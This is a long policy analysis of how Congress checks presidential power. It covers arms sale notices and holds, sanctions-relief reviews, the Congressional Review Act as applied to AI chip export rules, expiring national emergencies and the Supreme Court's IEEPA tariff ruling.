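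In a foreign military sale, the Defense Department buys American weapons on a foreign government's behalf. In a direct commercial sale, an American company sells them to the foreign government under an export license from the State Department. If a sale of either kind is large enough, the president must notify the Speaker of the House, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and then wait before going ahead with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives the thresholds.

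| | Close allies | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 15 days | 30 days |
| Major defense equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defense goods and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction (government sales) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms (commercial licenses) | $1 million | $1 million |

The close allies are NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. Congress set the $14 million and $50 million figures in 1981, and inflation has since pushed sales of ever smaller real value above them. The waiting period is measured in calendar days and keeps running while Congress is in recess, so a notice sent in early August can expire before members return.

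During the wait, Congress can stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. The AECA makes these resolutions hard to block in the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee has 10 days to make a recommendation, or five for government sales to close allies. After that, any senator who supports the resolution can move to take it from the committee. The Senate can debate that motion for at most one hour and the resolution itself for at most 10, and senators cannot amend the resolution. Because debate is limited, a simple majority can pass it.

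The House has no equivalent. A resolution gets priority there only if the Foreign Affairs Committee sends it to the floor, and the AECA gives members no way to force the committee to do so. A chair who supports a sale can therefore prevent a House vote by not acting on the resolution.

The president can also skip the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale "in the national security interests of the United States". The certification must include a detailed justification, but the AECA does not define an emergency.

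### Two fights over sales to Saudi Arabia

Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the AECA, by Khawam's count, and none has blocked a sale. The closest attempt came in 1986. On April 8, President Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Senate voted against the sale 73 to 22 on May 6. The House followed the next day, 356 to 62, one day before the waiting period ended.

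Reagan vetoed the resolution on May 21 and wrote the same day to the Senate majority leader, Robert Dole, that he would drop the Stingers from the package. On June 5 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short of two-thirds, and the Sidewinders and Harpoons went to Saudi Arabia. The resolution had lost seven supporters since May even though more senators were present. The concession probably saved the rest of the sale, but Reagan made it only because Congress had come so close to blocking the sale.

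Congress had also won concessions in 1981, before *Chadha*, when the two chambers could still block a sale without the president's signature. The House voted against selling Saudi Arabia a package that included AWACS radar planes. Reagan then gave Congress written commitments about the sale, and the Senate declined to block it. A 1985 law barred delivery of the planes until the president certified that those commitments had been met.

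The second fight, in 2019, grew out of the war in Yemen. Members had held up arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because a Saudi-led coalition's airstrikes were killing civilians there, and the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi hardened their opposition. On May 24, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified Congress of an emergency, citing Iranian threats, which let 22 sales worth about $8.1 billion go ahead without a wait. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that members had placed informal objections, called holds, on 15 of the 22, six of them for more than a year.

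The inspector general concluded that Pompeo had followed the AECA's requirements. The review did not judge whether there was an emergency, because the act does not define the term. But its timeline weakens the case for urgency, since officials were considering an emergency certification by early April, about seven weeks before Pompeo signed it. That was long enough to send an ordinary notice and complete the 30-day wait. The State Department quickly issued licenses for the commercial sales, but by November foreign governments had signed only three of the eight government-to-government sales. The department replied that the most critical deliveries had come quickly and that the certification had signaled American resolve.

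In June the Senate passed 22 resolutions against the sales, voting on 20 of them together. The House passed three, covering precision-guided munitions and related parts, and President Trump vetoed them on July 24. None of the override attempts on July 29 won more than 46 votes. Unlike Reagan, Trump did not need to give anything up, because the Senate majority against him was narrow. By the time the House voted, the State Department had already issued the licenses.

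### The emergency waiver becomes routine

Presidents had used the AECA's emergency waiver three times before 2019, in 1979, 1984 and 1990, according to the inspector general. Members of both parties threatened to abolish it after the 2019 sales but did not follow through. Since then, both parties' administrations have used it far more often. Secretary of State Antony Blinken used it three times for Ukraine and twice for Israel. The Stimson Center's *Emergency Declaration for Arms Transfers to Israel* questioned the need for the Israeli waivers, because sales to Israel require a wait of only 15 days.

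Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the waiver in February 2025 for about $4 billion in arms for Israel, including more than 35,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale* (2025). He used it again in March 2026, during the war with Iran, for Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait, and then in May during a fragile ceasefire. The State Department valued the May sales at nearly $9 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put the total above $25 billion. He also said only one of the sales involved weapons ready for immediate export, according to his office's *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin* (2026).

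The war made an emergency easier to justify than it was in 2019. But a waiver saves little time if the manufacturer hasn't built the weapons yet. A drafter could limit the waiver to goods the seller can deliver within, say, 60 days, or make each waiver expire unless Congress later approves the sale.

### The review before the formal notice

Congress has most of its influence over arms sales before formal notice arrives. In February 1976 the Defense Department promised by letter to give Congress confidential early notice of large sales. The State Department reorganized this practice in 2012 as "tiered review". It now tells the two committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and look into who will use the weapons and why.

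The chair and the senior minority member of each committee can place a hold during this review. By custom, the State Department does not send formal notice until it has dealt with their concerns. This gives four people more practical power over a sale than most of Congress has during the formal wait. It also helps the executive, which can quietly change or drop a sale without embarrassing the foreign government. Objections to financing can have a similar effect. In 2016, after members objected to subsidizing Pakistan's purchase of eight F-16 fighters, the administration told Pakistan to pay with its own money, and the American offer expired unsigned.

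The committee hold is only a custom, as the Trump administration showed in February 2025. The Biden administration had begun informal review of about $8 billion in arms for Israel. The Republican chairs of both committees supported the sales, and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, lifted her hold, according to JNS's *Administration acts to arm Israel*, an opinion article. Meeks kept his hold. The State Department sent formal notice anyway, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump administration moves to send $8 billion in arms to Israel* (2025). The package included 3,000 Hellfire missiles, with deliveries to start in 2028, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump announces $7B arms sale, circumventing congressional review*.

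Meeks accused the administration of bypassing Congress. JNS disagreed, because the administration had answered his questions, offered briefings and then sent the sales through the formal review. Meeks is right that the administration had broken the custom, but JNS is right about the statute, which doesn't mention holds. The custom itself is arguably flawed, since it let one member of the minority party stop a sale that both committee chairs supported.

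The administration has since gone around Meeks several more times. In May 2025 it sent formal notice of arms sales to the United Arab Emirates despite the hold he had placed because of the country's support for a militia in Sudan. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* called this a serious blow to one of the few practical tools Congress has. In early 2026 the administration gave him an hour's warning of more than $6 billion in sales to Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026). That June it went ahead with a $700 million sale to Turkey without invoking an emergency or giving him a written rationale, as he complained in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on State Department Bypassing Congress on Arms Sale*.

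A custom like this lasts as long as the executive fears how Congress would respond to a breach. Khawam points out that breaking the custom could provoke Congress into writing tighter statutes, but that threat means little while the president's party controls both chambers and its committee chairs support the sales.

Congress can give committee leaders a right to information, but it cannot make holds binding, because *Chadha* rules out a veto by a committee or by one member. The AECA already requires 30 days' notice before the weapons in a government-to-government sale ship, if the chair and the senior minority member of either committee both request it. Congress could also start the waiting period only when the agency has supplied a fixed set of documents, so that the executive would not save time by rushing the notice.

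### Sales that never need notice

A value threshold lets smaller transfers go ahead without notice. The inspector general found that from January 2017 the State Department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that were too small to need notice. They averaged less than $3 million each but totaled $11.2 billion, more than the 2019 emergency sales. Some included parts for the same kinds of precision-guided weapons that members of Congress were holding up in larger sales. The department knew this, and its reply called the holds "informal, non-binding". A statute can narrow this gap by applying the threshold to the total value of everything one buyer receives over a year or two.

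The executive can also move goods to a licensing system with no notice requirement. Congress anticipated this for major defense equipment, and the AECA requires notice even when the Commerce Department licenses it. But in 2020 the government moved some firearms from State Department to Commerce licensing, where the notice rules were weaker. Commerce regulations later required notice to Congress of certain sales of semiautomatic firearms worth at least $4 million, four times the AECA threshold. In September 2025 BIS removed that requirement because ECRA did not call for it and it burdened industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule* (2025). If Congress wants notice of chip sales to last, it has to put the requirement in a statute.

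### Review of sanctions relief for Iran and Russia

Congress has applied the same design to decisions to ease sanctions on foreign countries. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 required President Obama to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress and barred him from lifting statutory sanctions until a review period ended. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 did much the same for any significant easing of sanctions on Russia.

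Obama threatened to veto the Iran law before agreeing to a compromise, and Trump called the Russia law "seriously flawed" as he signed it. Both accepted the laws because the margins were overwhelming. The Senate passed the Iran law 98 to 1 and the Russia law 98 to 2. Congress has rarely managed to add a new check to powers the president already held, as it did with these laws.

The two laws improve on the AECA's timetable. The review lasts 30 days, or 60 in the summer, when Congress is usually in recess. If both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, the president still cannot put the policy into effect while he decides whether to veto the resolution or while Congress tries to override his veto.

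The weak point in these laws is the Senate. Unlike the AECA, they did not limit Senate debate on a resolution, and ending debate takes 60 votes. In September 2015 the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution against the Iran agreement, two votes short, so Obama never had to veto it.

The main test of the Russia law came in January 2019. The Treasury Department had notified Congress that it would lift sanctions on Rusal, a giant aluminum producer, and two related companies after their main owner, the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska, agreed to give up majority control. Eleven Republican senators joined the Democrats against the plan, but the vote to end debate was 57 to 42, three short of the 60 votes needed. The next day the House voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions, well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Treasury lifted them later that month.

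Almost every senator had voted to create these reviews, but fewer were willing to use them to oppose a particular decision by the president. Members of the president's party may support a check in principle and still vote with him when it applies.

### The Congressional Review Act and chip rules

While the AECA and the sanctions laws cover particular decisions, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 covers regulations from nearly every agency. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. Thirty senators can bring a resolution out of committee, and debate is limited, so the resolution needs only a simple majority. If it becomes law, the rule is void and the agency cannot issue another in substantially the same form unless Congress authorizes it.

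The act covers export control rules, even though ECRA exempts them from public comment and most court review. In May 2026, after a request from Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO went further and concluded that Commerce's press release announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce should therefore have sent it to Congress first.

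Commerce argued that the press release only began the process of repealing the Diffusion Rule, and that it simply told the public how officials would use their enforcement discretion. GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final, but the order to stop enforcing the rule was final because it applied without any further step. GAO reasoned that agencies may set enforcement priorities, but that this order suspended the rule for everyone and changed what companies had to do in practice. Commerce had itself predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which was hard to reconcile with its claim that it was only managing its staff.

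GAO's reading closes off a way of changing chip policy without telling Congress, but it came slowly. Warren asked for a decision in November 2025, six months after the press release, and GAO took almost six more months to reach one. BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule six months after that.

Members have used the act to challenge export control decisions at least twice. In July 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a resolution against a Biden administration rule that restricted firearms exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Advances Bills on Gun Export Controls, Entity List* (2024). It had little chance in the Democratic-controlled Senate. The U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026), introduced in March 2026 by Warren and ten other Democratic senators, targeted BIS's one-year suspension of a rule that had extended export restrictions to companies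 owned by firms already on its lists. The resolution reached the Senate calendar in April.

Nobody appears to have introduced a resolution against the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China. The rule was a natural target because a successful resolution would have restored the presumption of denial and stopped BIS from making the same change again. The deadline for introducing one would have passed in the spring.

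Such a resolution would still have faced a veto. The act works best when a new president wants to cancel the previous one's rules. American Action Forum's *CRA Tracker* counted 23 resolutions in the 2021–2022 Congress, three of which became law. A minority can use the act to put senators on the record, but it usually loses. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) lists four votes on such resolutions between mid-July and December 1, all of which failed by two to five votes.

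The act is also awkward for export controls because it does not cover decisions about a named party, such as a license for one company to sell to one buyer, and because Congress must accept or reject a rule whole. The November 2026 rule tightened controls on overseas data centers and dropped the control on model weights. A member who wanted the model weights control back would have to vote to strike down the data center restrictions too, and BIS might then be unable to reissue them.

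### Disapproval or approval

All four laws let the action go ahead if Congress does nothing. A drafter can instead write the law so that the action stops unless Congress votes for it. On September 11, 2015, for example, the House rejected a measure to approve the Iran agreement, 162 to 269. That vote had no legal effect under the review law, but it would have blocked the sanctions relief if the law had required approval.

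The two designs also take different amounts of Congress's time. Under disapproval, members can ignore routine actions and debate only those they oppose. Even so, debating each of the 22 resolutions in 2019 for the full ten hours would have taken the Senate 220 hours. Under approval, Congress has to vote on every action it wants to allow. Between July 14 and December 1, 2026, the Senate held 90 recorded votes, just over half of them on nominations. It could not vote on all of BIS's license applications at that pace, so requiring approval for each one would in effect ban most of those exports, including sales to allies that nobody opposes.

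Under an approval requirement, a committee chair or party leader who can keep the resolution off the floor can also block an action that majorities in both chambers support. An approval law therefore needs a guaranteed vote by a fixed date even more than a disapproval law does.

Congress has combined the two in the Atomic Energy Act, which governs agreements to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. An agreement that meets nine conditions meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. If the president exempts an agreement from any of the conditions, Congress must enact a resolution approving it. India had tested nuclear weapons and refused inspections of some of its facilities, so it could not meet all nine conditions. President Bush therefore needed Congress to approve the agreement with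 India, which it did in 2008 by votes of 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

This approach reserves floor time for the exceptions. It depends on conditions that the executive cannot quietly reinterpret, because the president has a strong incentive to conclude that an agreement meets them. For chips, a statutory performance threshold and a list of countries would be harder to reinterpret than a requirement that a sale be consistent with national security.

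## Setting an end date for the power

Congress can also limit how long the president holds a power, but this restrains him only if the power ends when Congress does nothing. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, for example, lets the president charge a temporary duty on imports for up to 150 days. The duty then ends unless Congress passes a law extending it, so a president who wants to keep it needs a majority in both chambers.

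Emergencies under the National Emergencies Act (NEA) expire after one year unless the president renews them by publishing a notice and informing Congress. Members who want to end a renewed emergency then face his veto. According to *Delegation Running Ratchet*, a limit that depends on Congress acting does not make it any easier for Congress to take back delegated power.

### How export controls outlived their statute

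ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had an end date, and Congress repeatedly let the act lapse. Each time, the president declared a national emergency under IEEPA and kept the Commerce Department's export rules in force by executive order. The emergency dates below come from the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

| Emergency declared | Emergency ended | What Congress had done |
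|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | December 1983 | Extended the act for a few months |
| March 1984 | July 1985 | Amended and renewed the act |
| September 1990 | September 1993 | Extended the act to June 1994 |
| June 1994 | August 1994 (a new order replaced it) | Extended the act for a few weeks |
| August 1994 | April 2001 | Revived the act in November 2000, until August 2001 |
| August 2001 | Still in force in June 2026 | Passed ECRA in August 2018 |

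At first the end date did some good, since the lapse of 1984 ended with a revised law. But during the next lapse, in 1990, Congress passed a renewal that would have required sanctions on companies that helped spread chemical and biological weapons. President George H. W. Bush objected to mandatory sanctions and pocket-vetoed the bill that November. On the same day he declared a separate emergency over those weapons. He could reject the bill without giving up export controls because IEEPA already let him keep them in place.

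The long gap began in 1994. Clinton (1994), in *Executive Order 12923*, found that foreigners' "unrestricted access" to American goods and technology after the act expired was an unusual and extraordinary threat. Foreign buyers had always wanted those goods, and the only change was that Congress had not renewed the act in time. In August 2018, Trump (2018) said more directly in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* that the emergency had to continue "because the Congress has not renewed" the act. He signed ECRA five days later.

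Between June 1994 and August 2018, the Export Administration Act was in force for less than a year. The computer controls that Congress wrote into the 1997 defense bill were therefore part of a licensing system that rested mostly on emergency orders.

Congress had never decided to give up export controls. In September 2001 the Senate passed a replacement by 85 to 14, but the House did not pass one. The president kept the power during the gap because the lapsed statute overlapped with a broader one, IEEPA. It lets the president regulate exports in an emergency, and it does not rule out another law's expiry as grounds for declaring one. The Commerce Department did lose some enforcement tools, since for years IEEPA carried lower maximum penalties, and Congress could no longer demand conditions in exchange for a renewal.

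ECRA's transition clause in the U.S. Code continued all the rules, orders and licenses that presidents had kept in force under IEEPA. This history is the most likely reason ECRA has no general end date, since the old act's end date had weakened the legal basis of the controls without giving Congress more say over them. A few sanctions provisions of the old act remain in force under IEEPA, as International Trade Compliance Update explains, so presidents have kept renewing the 2001 emergency declaration even though the gap it was meant to fill has closed.

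To put an end date on ECRA, Congress would also have to stop the president from using IEEPA as a substitute. Congress has narrowed IEEPA before, and since 1988 has barred presidents from using it to restrict trade in books, films and other informational materials. But if a similar limit worked for chips, a lapse in ECRA would leave no controls on them, which is the opposite of what critics of the H200 sales want.

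Those critics would do better to put the end date on the permission to sell. If a statute banned sales of a class of chips to China but let the president allow them for one year at a time, the ban would return if Congress did nothing. IEEPA would be a poor way around such a law because it gives the president no obvious authority to allow an export that another statute forbids.

### One-year emergencies that last for decades

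In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, presidents facing a crisis often acted without authority and then asked Congress to approve what they had done or to protect them from lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress switched in the twentieth century to granting emergency powers in advance. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 at first covered only dealings with wartime enemies, but in the 1930s Congress extended it to emergencies declared in peacetime. During the Cold War, presidents used it to freeze foreign assets, restrict exports and limit American investment abroad. The government also cited it in court to defend a temporary duty on all imports.

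Congress meant the NEA and IEEPA to bring these powers under control, and it required yearly renewal so that presidents would reconsider each emergency. But presidents have routinely renewed most of them. The Brennan Center's list, which runs to June 24, 2026, includes 47 emergencies that presidents had declared or renewed in the previous 12 months. Their average age was about 13 years, and 12 of them were more than 20 years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. A few others may still be in force, though the list shows no recent renewal for them.

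Congress pays little attention to the renewals. In November 2026, four of them entered the Congressional Record on a day when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds (Bureaucracy Times, *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook*, 2026). Two months earlier, President Trump had renewed the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks, the 25th annual renewal in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

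The expiry date ends emergencies that no president wants to keep. President Obama never renewed the one he declared over swine flu in 2009, and President Biden did not renew one on critical minerals that he inherited. An administration can also let an emergency lapse by forgetting the date. According to the Brennan Center, a 1995 emergency on Iran technically lapsed for two months in early 2018 because President Trump renewed it late.

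The NEA also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether an emergency should end. Congress ignored this requirement for decades. Opponents of President Reagan's trade embargo on Nicaragua argued in court that the emergency behind it had ended because neither chamber had met to consider it. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987). It reasoned that Congress meant the requirement to give an emergency's critics a chance to force a vote, and that supporters did not have to win a vote to keep the emergency going.

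When a statute requires Congress to vote on an emergency by a set date, the drafter can add a sentence ending the emergency if either chamber fails to vote by then. Without that sentence, nothing happens if Congress misses the deadline.

### Votes to end emergencies

For a long time the routine renewals drew little objection from Congress, because presidents mostly used emergencies for sanctions that members supported. Congress did not try to end any emergency that invoked IEEPA until 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes the few emergencies declared under other laws before 2019 as responses to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina.

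President Trump broke with that pattern in February 2019. Congress had refused him $5.6 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency to find the money elsewhere. When he announced it, he said "I didn't need to do this" (quoted by the Cato Institute) and explained that he wanted to build faster. The NEA does not define an emergency, so the admission did not make the declaration invalid.

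Since then, resolutions to end emergencies have won a majority in at least one chamber several times.

| Emergency | House | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border wall, early 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Vetoed; House override failed, 248–181 |
| Border wall, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Vetoed; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
| Covid-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Signed |
| Tariffs on Canada, 2025–26 | 219–211 | 51–48, then 50–46 | Did not reach the president |
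| Tariffs on Brazil, October 2025 | No vote | 52–48 | Did not reach the president |
| Worldwide tariffs, 2025 | No vote | 49–49, then 51–47 | Did not reach the president |

Only 13 House Republicans voted for the first resolution to end the border emergency, according to Just Security's *Time to Rehabilitate the Legislative Veto*, and the March 2019 attempt to override Trump's veto fell 38 votes short. Majorities in both chambers voted twice to end the emergency, but it lasted until President Biden won the 2020 election and ended it on his first day in office. Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term.

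The Covid-19 emergency, which Biden was ready to give up, is still the only one Congress has ended by resolution.

The tariff emergencies of 2025 tested the NEA on a policy that divided Trump's own party. He had declared emergencies over fentanyl and trade deficits and used them to claim power under IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. Republican Senator Rand Paul, quoted by Dreeben and colleagues, saw no rationale for "an emergency with 80 countries". The Senate voted against the duties on Canada in April 2025. In October it voted against them again, and also against the duties on Brazil and the worldwide tariffs.

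The House did not vote for most of that time because its leaders had suspended the deadlines for a vote. Under the NEA, a House committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full House must then vote within three days. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions on the Canadian and other fentanyl emergencies. It passed a similar rule for the worldwide tariffs in April and later extended the suspension through January 2026. When leaders tried to extend it again in February, three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the extension, 217 to 214. The House voted against the Canadian duties the next day.

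Nine days after that vote, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, and the president ended them. In March he nonetheless renewed the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs for another year, which keeps IEEPA's other powers available to him.

A fast-track vote written into law may never happen. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, so a majority can suspend a procedure that an earlier Congress enacted, as with the frozen calendar. Blocking the vote helps the president if his action continues until Congress votes against it. If the action expires unless Congress approves it, blocking the vote ends the action, so his allies have a reason to let the vote happen.

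### The tariffs that had to end

After losing in court, Trump used Section 122 to impose a 10 percent duty on imports from around the world, starting February 24, 2026. The law's 150-day limit ran out on July 24. Congress was unlikely to extend the duty with voters angry about prices and midterm elections due in November, according to Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*. Congress let the duty expire, so opponents did not have to pass a resolution or override a veto.

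Replacement tariffs took effect as the old duty expired. The administration had spent the spring preparing them under Section 301, the unfair trade statute. ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) describes duties of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 trading partners that supply 99 percent of American imports. The stated reason was that these partners did too little to keep out goods made with forced labor. Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House tax committee, called that reason "too convenient to be taken seriously".

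The episode resembles the lapse of the Export Administration Act because in both cases the executive switched to another statute and largely kept its policy. But Section 301 required more of the executive than IEEPA had. The trade representative had to investigate, propose the duties and make a case against each partner. In the meantime, some governments tightened their enforcement and won lower rates. India's rate, for example, fell from 12.5 to 10 percent. Section 301 duties also end after four years unless an industry that benefits from them asks to continue them.

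The time limit therefore forced the administration to use a law with more conditions. How much an end date achieves depends on the president's next-best power. Before choosing a date, a drafter should list the other statutes that could support the same policy, and either amend them or accept that the date will change only the policy's legal basis. That list starts with IEEPA for chip exports and includes Section 301 for chip duties.

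Section 122 also does not specify whether a president may let a duty expire and then proclaim a new one on similar grounds. Trump did not try this in July, but a careful drafter would require a minimum interval between uses or new facts for a second one.

### Ending emergencies without a vote

Several bills would give national emergencies a time limit like Section 122's. The best known is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Republican Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 after the border declaration. It would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it, and would have required approval for each yearly renewal. The Senate Homeland Security Committee approved the bill with 12 of its 14 members in support, according to The Fulcrum, which also describes a later version with a 20-day limit.

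The idea has supporters on the right and the left. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, compares presidents' use of emergency powers to an addiction that Congress has refused to treat. The Brennan Center, on the left, has campaigned for similar limits. A new House draft from June 2026, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require a president to issue an order and win a joint resolution of approval to extend an emergency past its first year.

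In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin argues that Congress now has an opportunity to start passing such limits. He and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

The main objection is that an end date could weaken sanctions. Nearly all current emergencies exist to freeze foreign assets or restrict dealings with named people and governments. If each one ended after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, a foreign government could try to wait out the deadline, and sanctions that most members support could lapse because Congress ran out of time or a committee chair blocked the vote. IEEPA reduces part of this risk by letting the president keep property frozen after an emergency ends if Americans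 have claims against it, but this exception does not cover restrictions on new transactions.

The 2019 bill addressed this objection by exempting emergencies that relied on IEEPA alone. The Senate report said this would preserve the president's "flexibility in deploying economic sanctions" (Federation of American Scientists 2019). The exemption covered all but three of the emergencies then in force. An emergency that combined IEEPA with other powers would still have needed approval, so a president could not have escaped a vote by adding IEEPA to a declaration.

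That exemption would have covered technology controls. The emergency behind the limits on American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies rests on IEEPA, as did the long continuation of the export rules. The exemption would probably have covered the tariff emergencies of 2025 too. A bill with this exemption would have stopped the border wall emergency but left most of the president's economic power unchanged.

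A second objection is that Congress does not have time. With the current number of emergencies, yearly approval would require nearly 50 resolutions in each chamber. This seems manageable, since the Senate decided 20 arms sale resolutions in a single vote in 2019, and a statute could let leaders group uncontroversial renewals in the same way. Members could demand a separate vote on any emergency they opposed.

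The harder problem is that Congress sometimes fails to renew laws it wants. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* recommends end dates of four to five years for laws passed in response to a crisis. It acknowledges that Congress might not renew them, but says this would perhaps show real disagreement about whether the crisis continues. The Export Administration Act is a strong counterexample, because it stayed expired for almost 17 years after 85 senators had voted to replace it.

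The right length depends on what law would apply if the power lapsed. A tariff or a new domestic power can end after 30 or 60 days with little danger, because the law returns to what it was before the president acted. A long-standing sanctions program needs a longer term, a guaranteed vote before the deadline and a period for winding down. A short term on the president's permission to sell chips to China would be safe if a statute otherwise banned the sales, because a missed deadline would stop new sales and leave the controls in place.

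## Making the limits enforceable in court

A ban or an end date does little if the executive can ignore it without having to answer to a judge. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's broadest tariffs after importers sued. People who object to selling AI chips to China have a much harder time suing, because ECRA blocks most lawsuits over export controls and loosening a control rarely costs any one person money.

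### The tariff ruling

In early 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from nearly every country. By April the total rate on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but it lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The government's case rested on those two words, which are 16 words apart in the statute.

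Six justices rejected the argument in *Learning Resources*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "regulate" does not usually include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate stock trading but, as the government admitted, cannot tax it. IEEPA lists nine verbs, including "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", and the eight besides "regulate" have nothing to do with raising revenue. The verbs also apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make part of the statute unconstitutional. The government cited *Algonquin*, the 1976 decision that allowed fees on imported oil under Section 232, but Roberts answered that Section 232 has much broader wording and mentions duties.

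Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to use clear wording when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, a court had upheld it under an earlier law with the same wording, and Congress then reused that wording in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also found it odd that, under the majority's ruling, the president could still block all imports from China but could not impose a $1 tariff on them. Thomas, writing separately, argued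 that importing is a privilege, so the constitutional limits on delegating legislative power do not apply to tariffs.

In a footnote relevant to chip controls, Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, namely the three dissenters and the three who joined Kagan's opinion. Roberts relied on the Constitution's grant of the tariff power to Congress alone, and he left open how courts should treat other powers that touch foreign affairs. A drafter therefore cannot count on judges to read a vague export statute against the president.

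### What the ruling left in place

The president can still use IEEPA to block, license or prohibit foreign transactions, so the ruling did not affect the limits on American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. The ruling makes it hard to use IEEPA to charge for chip exports, since six justices found that it gives the president no power to raise revenue. The administration collects its 25 percent charge on H200 chips under Section 232, which the ruling did not narrow.

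Kavanaugh predicted that the decision would change little, because the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". He listed five other tariff laws. Four days later the replacement duty under Section 122 took effect, and importers sued again. According to Gibson Dunn's *Section 122 Global Tariffs Invalidated by the Court of International Trade* (2026), the trade court ruled for three importers and dismissed the claims of states that had not imported anything. On May 12 an appeals court suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal, and the duty stayed in force until it expired in July.

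The importers' win was still substantial. Wiseman reports that monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March 2026, and that the government had to send refunds. But the president can get around a court ruling, like an end date, by turning to another statute.

### How ECRA keeps courts out

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rest on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It sets the public comment rules that BIS does not have to follow, and it lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set the decision aside. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts "the functions exercised under" ECRA from nearly all of this. The exceptions concern penalties, so a company can get a hearing if BIS fines it, but not if it objects to someone else's license.

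States tested the exemption in 2020. That January, the Trump administration transferred firearms and computer files for 3D-printing guns from the State Department's Munitions List to Commerce. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day, objecting, among other things, that Commerce had added a provision on files posted online without letting the public comment on it. In March, a district judge blocked the State Department's half of the change for the gun files.

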